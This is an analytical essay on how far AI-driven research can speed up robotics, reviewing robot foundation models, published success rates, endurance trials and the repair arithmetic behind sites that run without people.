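The law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, and Kwa's analysis gives a reason to doubt this. If half of research were coding and the mix were fixed, engineers could never produce more than twice as much code, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much. They may be testing several ideas that take little effort to try, where they once thought hard about one. Or much of the new code may be nearly worthless, in which case the limit is closer than the eightfold increase suggests.

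Computing power is a separate limit, because agents that write a thousand experiments still need chips to run them. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research only 1.8-fold. Doubling the pace of research takes a 3.5-fold gain in productivity, and a hundredfold gain speeds it up about 13-fold. These figures come from a formula whose exponents are rough, and it probably overstates the speedup for gains as large as a hundredfold.

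New improvements also get harder to find. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024, people doing original research found a new way of adjusting the network's weights, called Muon, which cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI systems have since found optimisations elsewhere, including one that made a piece of biology software over 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set that problem said the AI's strategy resembled that of the best humans, "but executed better". Agents that mainly execute known strategies well could run out of easy gains sooner than researchers who find new strategies.

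In a simple model of how these forces combine, each generation of AI doubles the productivity of research labour but takes 1.6 times as much research to build as the one before. Both numbers are invented. The first generation takes 12 months in every case.

| Computing power | Second generation | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never a limit | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |
| Fixed | 13.1 months | 14.3 months | 15.7 months |
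| Triples every year | 8.6 months | 6.9 months | 5.8 months |

The loop slows down if the stock of chips is fixed and speeds up if the stock triples every year, which is Kwa's figure for current growth. If each generation took 2.5 times as much research as the last, the loop would slow down even with unlimited chips. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say which case applies, but the table suggests that software progress could depend heavily on how fast people build chip plants and power stations, at least until machines can build them.

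### How far the loop reaches into robotics

Robotics research includes a lot of programming, and AI was already useful for some of it in 2023. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards, the code that scores a simulated robot's movements during training. *Eureka* trained a controller in simulation with each reward, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the code. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. In a 2024 sequel, *DrEureka*, a language model also chose how to vary conditions such as friction in the simulator. The resulting controller enabled a real four-legged robot to walk on top of a yoga ball.

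People chose the tasks and built the simulators in both projects. But GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week. Today's agents should be able to do much more of the job, such as building the simulator and comparing dozens of training methods overnight. How much this speeds up robotics depends on the kind of work.

| Work | Gain from faster AI research | What still takes time |
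|---|---|---|
| Control software | Large | Computing power |
| Simulation | Large | Measuring how real cables, grease and rubber behave |
| Trials on real robots | Moderate, from needing fewer trials | Robot hours, repairs, resetting the scene |
| Wear tests | Small | Running the parts until they fail |
| New hardware | Moderate, from better designs | Making moulds, machining parts, waiting for suppliers |
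| Factories | Small | Construction and installing machines |

Simulation can't fully replace real trials. Microsoft's transceiver robot failed more than twice as often on the real machine as in simulation. But some real trials are quick. To be 95% confident that a robot fails at no more than one repair in 1,110, an engineer needs about 3,330 successes in a row. At five minutes per repair, one robot would need about 12 days, and ten would need just over one day. An AI agent could supervise the robots day and night.

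Running more robots doesn't reveal wear any sooner, because each gearbox still ages at the same rate. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a robot runs for 7,200 hours on average between breakdowns. If breakdowns were purely random, running 100 robots for nine days without a breakdown would be good enough evidence. But a gearbox that always wears out after 5,000 hours would also pass this test, since each robot would have run for only 216 hours. Finding the fault takes nearly seven months of continuous running. Engineers can shorten this with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they need slow tests to learn how the extra strain relates to normal wear.

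Suppose a company needs five versions of a robot arm to get one that lasts. Each version takes six weeks of software and simulation work and ten weeks of making and testing the hardware, so the project takes 80 weeks. If AI made the software work instant, the project would still take 50 weeks. If AI instead designed the arm well enough to need only two versions, the project would take 32 weeks, even with the software work as slow as before. Choosing the right design early would therefore help more than working faster, but it requires the kind of judgement that the agents lacked when they dropped their best hypotheses after a few weak tests.

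## How many kinds of physical work one robot can do

Engineers program most factory robot arms for one job at a time, which works well when an arm repeats the same weld for years. A site that repairs itself needs hundreds of different jobs done, many of them rarely, and writing a program for each would take far too long. Researchers are therefore training robot foundation models. Each is a single neural network, trained on data from many tasks and often many robots, that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

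### From pictures to movements

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Four billion of them are in a network that Google had already trained to understand images and text. Most of the rest are in a smaller network that produces movements.

The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with some pictures from the last few seconds, the angles of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler". The smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 motor commands, which is one second of movement for most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model uses new pictures to work out the next set. It can therefore correct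 itself two or three times a second.

Two other models help with longer jobs. A planner breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator then draws what the cameras should see a few seconds later, updating the picture at least every four seconds. The picture can show how the gripper should hold the handle, which the written step doesn't specify.

The training data come from four sources. People steer robots remotely, which records the exact command for every movement but takes an operator's time for every hour of data. Video of people working costs much less to collect, but it doesn't record motor commands or forces. Simulation also costs little, but its data are useful only if the simulated cables and rubber behave like real ones. The fourth source is the robots' own attempts, many of which fail.

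A model trained to copy every recording would copy the failures too, so Physical Intelligence labels each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the method on laundry folding by training on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and then on all of them. The model trained with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while the extra data could make a model trained without labels worse. A robot's botched repairs can therefore help to train the next version.

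Robots can also practise one difficult movement by trial and error. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, in *RL Token*, added a small network to a foundation model and let it practise each task for a few hours at most. *A Polish-founded robot that drives screws faster than humans* gives the results, in successes per ten minutes:

| Task | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lining up a tiny screw | 1.7 | 14 |
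| Threading a zip tie | 2.8 | 13 |
| Plugging in an ethernet cable | 147 | 400 |
| Plugging in a power cord | 136 | 600 |

Four hundred ethernet plugs in ten minutes is one every 1.5 seconds, so the count presumably covers only the final push, not fetching the cable. Physical Intelligence says the practice targets the last millimetre of each task.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

On tasks that appeared in its training data, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time. On unfamiliar tasks, or familiar ones on an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds 60 to 80% of the time. The tests covered four kitchens and two bedrooms that the model had never seen, where it had to follow three to six instructions in a row. It also scooped rice into a cooker and wiped a pair of headphones, although nobody had collected robot data for either task.

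The robot needed coaching for longer unfamiliar jobs. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it succeeded when a person talked it through the steps ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"). After the team trained the planner on the coach's words, the robot did about as well without the coach. In an early air-fryer experiment, half an hour spent improving the wording of the explanation raised the success rate from 5% to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. An AI agent could presumably do such coaching from a repair manual.

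Ai and colleagues admit that "unfamiliar" is hard to define. Their data contain so many scenes that an appliance similar to an "unfamiliar" one may appear somewhere, perhaps in a video of a person. A new pump in a data centre likewise has bolts and hoses like those on the old one, so whether it counts as unfamiliar may matter less to an operator than to a scientist.

Google DeepMind has published success rates for each task with Gemini Robotics 2, its model from July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that it is the company's first model to control an entire humanoid, including the legs. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the results:

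| Robot | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, moving its whole body | Pick up an object from a shelf 76%, a table 68%, the floor 46% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb 92%, tie a rubbish bag 44%, close a ziplock bag 40%, screw in a bulb 36%, use a dustpan 32% |
| Two fixed arms with two-fingered grippers | Insert a part precisely 90%, sort tools into kits 79%, pick up and place objects 74% |

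All five figures for the five-fingered hands are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 trials each. With so few trials, the true rate for screwing in a bulb could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%, still far below the rate for unscrewing one. Google has since announced a faster robotics model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists in its references.

The highest success rates come from Generalist AI, an American start-up. Its *GEN-1*, from April 2026, reports an average success rate of 99% after one hour of robot data for each task, compared with 64% for earlier models on the same tasks. The skills ranged from folding boxes to fixing vacuums, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Elite Robots (2026), which supplied the arms, reports that they stacked blocks more than 1,800 times and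 folded boxes more than 200 times without anyone stepping in.

If a robot succeeds 200 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 67. After 1,800 successes in a row, we can be equally confident that it is below 1 in 600. A large data centre whose robots could call a person only once a month would need a failure rate of 1 in 1,110. Block stacking may well be that reliable, but folding boxes is closer to repair work, and the evidence for its reliability is weaker. Oitzman reported that Generalist said some tasks need more than 99% reliability. Generalist's newer model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from a few examples, according to Radical Ventures, an investor in the company.

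Chinese groups have collected data on a similar scale. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real robot movements. The model succeeded on 74.5% of tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, and on 57.4% in a larger version, 10.8 points more than the previous best. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a much broader test on real machines, in which Robbyant's model attempted 100 tasks on each of four kinds of robot. It beat its competitors, but it had 130 training examples of every task, so the test measured how quickly it learned rather than how well it handled unfamiliar tasks.

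Tests run outside the companies have found lower success rates. *The Imitator Game* (2026) tested real robots on tasks they had never practised, after showing them a video of a person doing each one. The best three models succeeded 25 to 33% of the time. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in April 2025, succeeded about 4% of the time. It was at a disadvantage because it received a written caption instead of the video, and π0.7 is probably much better. But Physical Intelligence had presented π0.5 as able to tidy entirely new kitchens, so its low score is a good reason to have outsiders test the newer models too.

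Other companies mostly publish videos. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, looked for success rates from Figure, Tesla and Unitree and found none. In January 2026, Figure showed its robot working at a dishwasher for four minutes. Such a video shows that the robot did the job once, but not how many attempts failed. Google's own video also makes its robots look better than they are, because the model was trained specifically for every task in it, as Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* points out. Engadget adds that people were controlling the robots in one well-known demonstration of Tesla's Optimus.

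A robot's speed is hard to compare with a person's. GEN-1 is about three times as fast as earlier robots, and Parada concedes that Google's robots still move too slowly. *A Polish-founded robot that drives screws faster than humans* reports 14 screws in ten minutes, or one every 43 seconds. A person holding the screwdriver would easily beat that, so the title's claim is plausible only if the comparison is with a person steering the robot remotely.

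### How fast the skills are improving

Progress has been very fast on rehearsed tasks and slower on longer jobs that need planning. Generalist's success rate on rehearsed tasks rose from 64% with its previous model to 99% with GEN-1, which came out only five months later. That cut failures 36-fold, equivalent to halving them about five times. When Google replaced its April planner with the July one, the share of tasks that its robots completed rose from 49% to 60%. Failures fell by about a fifth in under four months, and at that rate they would halve roughly every ten months. Two versions of one system are too few to establish a trend, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously.

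Physical work has no good equivalent of METR's time horizon beyond METR's own two-minute figure for making coffee. Robots have since done longer tasks. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence reported tasks of more than ten minutes after adding a memory to its models. But the length of a physical task is a poor guide to its difficulty. Screwing in a bulb takes a person about as long as unscrewing it, but Google's humanoid failed eight times as often when screwing it in. A doubling time for task length would therefore not show when robots will be able to repair a pump.

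Researchers have looked instead for a scaling law, a formula that predicts how much a robot gains from more data. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports a clean test with five sets of training data, from 200 to 3,000 hours, and the same amount of computing for each. Success on unfamiliar tasks with real robots followed a straight line:

success rate = *a* + *b* × log₂(hours of data)

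Every doubling of the data added the same number of percentage points, *b*. This trend cannot continue forever, because it would eventually pass 100%.

When success rates are near 100%, it is more natural to measure progress by the fraction of remaining failures that each doubling of data removes. If each doubling removed a fifth of them (an invented figure), going from 80% success to one failure in 1,110 would take about 24 doublings, or almost 20 million times as much data. Generalist pretrained its earlier model on more than 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years of continuous movement. So nobody is likely to reach that reliability by collecting more general data alone.

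Practising a particular task is a far more efficient way to make a robot reliable at it. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) separates breadth, or coping with new objects and rooms, from depth, or doing one thing very precisely, and treats them as largely independent. In practice they seem to help each other. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* found that adding general data raised success when the amount of task data stayed at 5.6 hours, and that the best results, up to 99%, came from plenty of both. An unattended site could likewise use a broad model for rare jobs and give it extra practice on common ones.

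Variety in a robot model's training data matters more than quantity. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls this the most consistent finding in the field. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of π0.7's data hurt its performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth did. Each further pass over the same data also helps less. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a formula for this effect in language models predicted a robot model's losses well.

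According to *Physical AI*, the field has no universal exponents for these laws and no dependable link between a model's loss and its success on a real robot. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that the laws mostly describe training before a robot starts work, or extra computing during a single attempt. Existing laws do not describe a robot that keeps learning on the job for years, which would be the most useful kind at a site without people.

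### What a hand can feel

Extra data may not help if they leave out something essential, such as touch. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, made this argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. He writes that the skin on the gripping side of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, some to stretching of the skin, and others to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons add a sense of force.

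Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several matches and took about four times as long.

Robots have a far more limited sense of touch than people. π0.7 receives only pictures, joint angles and text, with no touch data. Most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says that no one has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Figure and Tesla said in 2025 that they would train their humanoids mainly on video of people working, which doesn't record what the people's hands feel.

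Brooks argues that the success of neural networks with speech, images and language doesn't show that they could learn dexterity too, because the data they learned from were never raw. Engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound and pictures so that a distant person could understand them, and writing had done the same for language. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch and play it back. He also thinks that most robots learn the wrong thing, a direct link from what they sense to what they do next, whereas people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

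Google's results partly support him. A hand with 22 movable joints failed at most of the tasks that required judging force and alignment together. But the match experiment can also be read as evidence against him, because the woman lit the match in under half a minute without any feeling in her fingertips. A repair that takes four times as long is a nuisance to an employer but matters much less at an unattended site with spare robots. However, the woman still had the force sense in her muscles and a lifetime of practice, and a robot would need substitutes for both.

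Other sensors could replace them. In the discussion between Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier compared the problem to self-driving cars, which use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. A robot might combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared. It can also get some information about force from its joints. When a plug jams, for example, the arm stops short of where the motors were trying to move it. Brooks himself points to a device from MIT that could supply the missing data. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside it, and works with the robot hand while feeling the forces on its joints. The robot hand's touch sensors record the contact.

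Simple grippers with better software have also done more than Brooks's article suggests. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos in 2025 that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to 1 to 3 centimetres. Plugging in an Ethernet cable requires much greater accuracy. Holson also proposed a "robot Olympics" of household challenges that any eight-year-old could do. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its robots had solved several of them after extra training. By April 2026, π0.7 could do some without the extra training, including turning a shirt inside out and driving through a door. Doors may therefore not stop Meta's robots for much longer.

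The grippers and the hands in Google's figures did different tasks, so the figures don't support Utomo's conclusion that two fingers are better than five. The grippers did not have to tie a rubbish bag, for example. The figures do show that a good deal of useful work needs only a gripper. A site could leave the rest to special tools, or avoid it with bigger handles and connectors that line themselves up, as in SoftBank's cable-free rack.

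### Bodies or brains

Brooks's argument is about both the robots' bodies and their training. Cotra mainly blames their control software, which she thinks also held back self-driving cars, while Lee blames the bodies as well, especially their hands and durability. This difference matters for forecasts because if the missing piece is software, an advance in AI could quickly put tens of thousands of existing robots to work, whereas new hands would first have to be designed, tested and manufactured.

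A fairly direct way to test which jobs a robot's body can do is to have a person control it remotely. If the person can do a job with the robot, the body is good enough for that job and only the software is missing. Failure is harder to interpret, because the body may be inadequate or the operator may be struggling with poor camera views and no sense of touch.

Every successful demonstration in the training data is a test of this kind. People steered robots through folding shirts and building boxes, so the hardware could do those tasks before the software could. Cotra's view gets even better support from the gains robots make with practice. Physical Intelligence's robots became eight times as productive at lining up screws with no change to their hardware. Operators may therefore underestimate what the hardware can do, because, like the robot, they can't feel the screw.

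*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a closer comparison, in which Google's planner gave instructions to a robot model and to a person controlling a robot remotely. According to Utomo, the planner completed 60% of tasks with the robot model and 74% with the person, so human control reduced failures from 40 to 26 per 100 tasks. The previous planner had completed 49% and 64%, so better planning helped almost as much as human control did. Both are improvements in the brain. The remaining 26 failures could come from the planner, the body or the controls, and the test doesn't separate these causes.

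In a different test, software did about as well as expert operators on their first attempt. Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms that none of them had used for this before. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model π0.7, which also had no folding data from those arms, succeeded 80% of the time. The operators would surely improve with practice, and the model might too.

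The evidence supports Cotra's view for gripper work on a table, but there is much less of it for five-fingered hands. The hand that unscrewed 92% of the bulbs was evidently strong enough to hold and turn one, so its failures at screwing them in may be due to software. An expert operator could test this in an afternoon by using the same robot hand to try to screw in 25 bulbs. Cotra would like a graph of how robot hands improve over time, and asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, robot hands are bad mainly because demand for them is weak.

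Lee raises the possibility that the human hand's abilities depend on living tissue, which heals after a cut and keeps working for decades. Engineers may be unable to match the hand, just as they can't build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch, even though aeroplanes are better than birds in some respects. Tests using remote operation can't rule this out, because a robot could complete a repair perfectly under a person's control and still have its elbow fail the next day.

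### Four repair jobs

None of the tests above involved repairing a data centre or a factory. The table matches four typical jobs with the closest measured skills.

| Job | Closest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seat a connector | Precise insertion 90%; an ethernet plug every 1.5 seconds after practice | Crowded racks, very rare failures |
| Trace a leak | Instrument reading 66%; wiping objects without training | Working out where to look |
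| Replace a bearing | Screwing in a bulb 36%; 14 tiny screws in ten minutes after practice | Large forces, and a way to tell whether the bearing will last |
| Rewire a cabinet | 13 zip ties in ten minutes after practice | Hundreds of steps with loose wires |

Seating a connector is the task closest to being solved. A gripper can do it, failures are obvious immediately, and a robot can practise all night on a spare switch. Google's 90% success rate means its failure rate must still halve about seven times to reach one in 1,110, but Generalist halved its failure rate on its own tasks five times in five months. Robots will also have to handle more than one design of plug. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) shows that adapting to new hardware is getting easier. After a few hours of data, the new model succeeded on 76% of tasks with one unfamiliar robot, against 33% for the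 previous version. According to its model card, it is still weak at tasks unlike those in its training. Since October 2026, customers have been able to train Physical Intelligence's models on their own data, so a data centre operator could try training one on its own cables.

Tracing a leak takes little dexterity. A robot has to open a panel, wipe the joints dry, wait, and see which one gets wet again. It must remember what it has checked, which the newer models can do for at least ten minutes. Robots are weakest at interpreting what they see. Google's planner reads instruments correctly 66% of the time and correctly judges a task's progress on a five-level scale 57% of the time. Cheap moisture and pressure sensors would help more than better vision. Mistakes usually do little harm, since a robot that wipes the wrong joint can try the next one, but a delay matters if the leak is dripping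 onto a live server.

Replacing a worn bearing in a pump is harder. The robot has to pull the old bearing off the shaft, often with great force, and press the new one on perfectly straight. People use a puller and a press for this, and a robot could too. A press that measures force and distance would probably detect a crooked bearing better than touch would. But a slightly damaged bearing may run normally for weeks, so the robot and its training software would get no prompt signal that the job had gone wrong. A site that only does its own upkeep could keep spare pumps and swap the whole unit. A site that makes its own parts would have to fit the bearings itself, but it could use a fixed machine designed for the job.

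Rewiring an electrical cabinet combines the difficulties. For a cabinet with 200 connections, driving 200 small screws would take under two and a half hours even at Physical Intelligence's measured rate, so speed is not the main problem. But if the robot gets each connection right 99% of the time, the chance that all 200 are right is only 13%. An electrical test after each connection could catch most errors, and if it caught 95% of them, the chance of a faultless cabinet would rise to 90%. The robot would still have to strip the wires, thread them past one another and notice where the cabinet differs from the drawing, and nobody has published a success rate for that whole sequence. Building cabinets with plug-in wiring would remove much of the work, because replacing a wire would mostly mean plugging in two connectors.

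## How long robots run without human help

A robot that can seat a connector or change a pump is of little use at an unattended site if someone has to reset it every day, or if its wrist fails after two months and nobody can replace it. Companies usually report endurance as a single number of hours, which can refer to three different things.

| Measure | What ends the count | How a company can flatter it |
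|---|---|---|
| Time between interventions | A person steps in, on site or remotely | Ignore remote advice; count a team of robots as one |
| Time between hardware failures | A part breaks and the robot stops | Ignore planned maintenance; test only new robots |
| Working life | The robot is no longer worth repairing | Estimate it from a short test |

A long mean time between failures does not imply a long life. In rich countries about one ten-year-old in 10,000 dies each year, which gives them a mean time between failures of 10,000 years, but hardly anyone lives past 100. Similarly, a fleet of new robots can have a very long mean time between failures until the gearboxes start to wear out.

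### Figure's robots at BMW and on a conveyor belt

Figure's second robot spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, taking sheet-metal parts from racks and placing them on a fixture for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, over 1,250 hours of running time and over 90,000 parts. The forearm failed most often, because it packs three joints and their electronics into a small space that gets hot. For its third robot, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

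The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so loading 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, an average of one every 150 seconds of running time. The job required one every 84 seconds, so either the robot was slower than that or its running time included a lot of waiting. The 1,250 hours were also split into 125 ten-hour shifts, which left people 14 hours between shifts to inspect and repair the robot.

Figure wanted the robot to load parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no interventions, which it defined as a person pausing or resetting the robot. Assembly Magazine noted that Figure did not publish results for these targets. The deployment therefore shows that a humanoid can do a factory job for months, but not how much human help the robot needed. On 30 June 2026, Figure announced that its Figure 03 robot had arrived at the same plant to do a harder job, sorting parts into the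 order the line needs them, according to 智东西's *Figure03机器人入驻宝马美国工厂，执行真实物流工作* (2026).

In May 2026, Figure streamed a much longer run. Three of its newer robots took turns at a conveyor belt, finding each parcel's barcode and turning it face down. According to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, the company had planned an eight-hour shift but kept going for 200 hours, and the robots handled 249,560 parcels, or one every 2.9 seconds. They dropped or misplaced some parcels, but Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there were no failures. A battery lasts about four hours. When one ran low, its robot walked to a wireless charger and another took over, so no single robot worked for close to 200 hours.

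Robots that detected a fault in themselves walked off for maintenance, according to Particle News' *Figure AI pushes humanoid robots to 40 hours in livestreamed warehouse test*, though this is an aggregator's summary and so a weak source. If it is right, "no failures" meant that the belt always had a robot, and individual robots may still have needed a person. Some viewers suspected remote control, according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot demonstrates 8-hour warehouse shift*, but Figure described the run as autonomous.

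Even if nothing broke, the 200-hour run shows with 95% confidence only that the robot's mean time between failures is above 67 hours. A robot with a mean of 67 hours would have a 5% chance of running 200 hours without a failure (e^(−200/67)).

In October 2026, a Figure 03 walked on a treadmill for nine days (216 hours), the longest run by a single humanoid. It took 1.2 million steps, about as many as its predecessor took in its entire time at BMW. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that Adcock wanted to push the robot until it broke, to find faults that short demonstrations miss. The robot drew its power from a cable, and although the test is a sensible one for legs, walking puts little strain on the forearms, which had failed most often at BMW.

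### Full shifts in China

Chinese companies have published more figures from factories. Xiaomi had humanoid robots sort parts at its car factory for a full eight-hour shift. Their success rate had risen from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% by July, according to Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, points out that Xiaomi would not say how many parts the robots sorted. Neely advises buyers to ask for a log of how often a robot stops, what it does then and who notices.

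In another trial, at an electronics manufacturer, a robot from PIABOT Robotics completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). The best figure comes from AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker. In June, it streamed several robots working at the inspection stations of an electronics line for six days. *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026) reports a total of just over 64 working hours and 17,625 items, with a success rate of 99.99%, which means one or two failures.

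Robots making 37 repairs a day at a large data centre would need a person once a month if they failed at one repair in 1,110. AgiBot's robots failed less often than that per item. They handled about 275 items an hour and failed once every 32 to 64 hours. At the same failure rate per task, the data centre's robots would go 8 to 16 months between failures. But their job would be much harder, because AgiBot's robots repeated the same few movements on a line that people had set up for them.

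AgiBot's robots did worse when the work was more varied. In November 2026, six of them ran a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours, stocking shelves, making coffee and clearing rubbish. They completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 customer greetings, and only four of the six passed the assessment. During the night, the cleaning robot found a full bin, left its route and ended up outside the shop. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) notes that the trial report did not specify whether the robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human help.

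Lou Lingtong, who runs Aitu, a maker of robots for clothing factories, told People's Daily Online that humanoid robots perform individual tasks well but can't run a whole production flow without people. In factories, dust and reflections interfere with their cameras, and continuous work overheats and wears out their parts.

### Batteries and simpler machines

Full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours on a charge, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). Charging is therefore the most frequent interruption, but also the easiest to automate. Figure used three robots to keep one workstation busy. Ubergizmo's *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (2026) describes a robot that instead changes its own batteries, so it can go back to work while the old pack charges.

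Battery packs wear out even if the robot swaps them. A robot that works around the clock and runs for four hours per charge needs 2,190 charges a year. If a pack lasts 1,500 charges, which is a guess, the robot needs a new one about every eight months. An unattended site would have to store replacement packs, and batteries degrade even in storage.

Simpler robots need less attention. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot with one arm on a wheeled base, unloads boxes from lorries and containers. The fleet has unloaded 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handles about 800,000 a week, according to *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). No humanoid has a comparable record, but the number of boxes doesn't show how often people had to help. If one box in 10,000 caused a problem, workers would have to deal with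 80 problems a week across the fleet.

Industrial arms are a mature technology, and their makers commonly quote tens of thousands of hours between hardware failures. They have an advantage over humanoids because they are bolted to the floor, take power from the mains and repeat movements that an engineer has checked. People also change their grease and cables on a schedule, which the quoted hours don't include. Lee thinks most factories will keep choosing machines like these over humanoids and have a person do the remaining few percent of the work. An unattended site could use arms for jobs that stay in one place and mobile robots for the rest.

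### Robots that repair robots

Lee's main doubt about scaling up humanoids is their durability. He gives the example of an elbow motor that wears out within a week, and contrasts prototypes that need repair after a few days with the human body, which can work for decades. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the maintenance of robots, along with mining and construction. Lee partly concedes this in their discussion, saying an AI population that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down weekly by constantly repairing or replacing them. But he thinks it would need tens of millions.

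Whether robots can keep up with their own breakdowns depends on the *repair ratio*, the hours of repair labour that a machine needs for each hour it operates:

repair ratio = hours of labour per repair ÷ hours between failures

If a robot fails every 200 hours and each repair takes another robot 10 hours, the ratio of repair time to time between failures is 0.05, so the fleet spends 5% of its labour on repairs. If the ratio is above 1, every hour of work creates more than an hour of repairs, and the fleet cannot keep up. In the table, the 67 hours are the lower limit from Figure's conveyor run, and the repair times are guesses.

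| Hours between failures | Robot labour per repair | Repair ratio | Labour left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 hours | 0.05 | 95% |
| 168 (one week) | 10 hours | 0.06 | 94% |
| 168 (one week) | 40 hours | 0.24 | 76% |
| 67 | 40 hours | 0.60 | 40% |
| 30 | 40 hours | 1.33 | None |

So a robot that breaks every week could still be useful at a site without people. An employer might reject it because of technicians' wages, shipping and lost production, but an unattended site only needs enough labour left after repairs to do its other jobs. Fleet size doesn't matter, because the number of robots available to make repairs grows in proportion to the number of breakdowns. In terms of labour, then, Lee's concession for a thousand robots applies equally to tens of millions.

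The ratio gets worse if repairs often fail. If only half of them work, each successful repair takes twice the labour. Working life adds a further cost, since the fleet must eventually replace every robot:

share of labour for upkeep = repair ratio + (hours to build a robot ÷ hours it lasts)

If a robot took 500 hours of robot labour to build and lasted 5,000 hours, building it would add 0.10 to the ratio of 0.05. The total of 0.15 would leave 85% of the labour. The build time and lifespan are invented, but by this formula a fleet can keep running with short-lived robots if they are quick to build.

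All of this assumes that robots can do the repairs. Robots are worst at work like taking apart a forearm and threading new cables through it. A designer could make the whole forearm a plug-in module that takes minutes to swap, but someone must then repair the broken forearm on a bench or supply a new one. The fleet also needs enough working robots to make repairs, and a faulty software update or a bad batch of gearboxes could disable them all at once.

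Spare parts are a bigger problem than labour. A fleet of 100 robots that each fail every 200 hours needs 4,380 repairs a year. Those repairs would take only 5% of the fleet's labour, but if half of them use up an actuator, the fleet needs 2,190 actuators a year, the number in 84 new Figure robots. A site that does only its own upkeep could buy actuators from a factory elsewhere, but a site that makes its own parts would need an actuator factory, and the bearings, magnets and chips that go into the actuators.

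### One intervention a year

A hundred robots running all year accumulate 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 hours. For the site to need a person only once in that year, the mean time between interventions must be 876,000 hours, or 100 years of operation per robot. The table starts from 200 hours, which takes Figure's conveyor run at face value.

| How often 100 robots may need a person | Hours between interventions | Doublings from 200 hours |
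|---|---|---|
| Each robot once a month | 730 | 1.9 |
| Each robot once a year | 8,760 | 5.5 |
| The whole fleet once a month | 73,000 | 8.5 |
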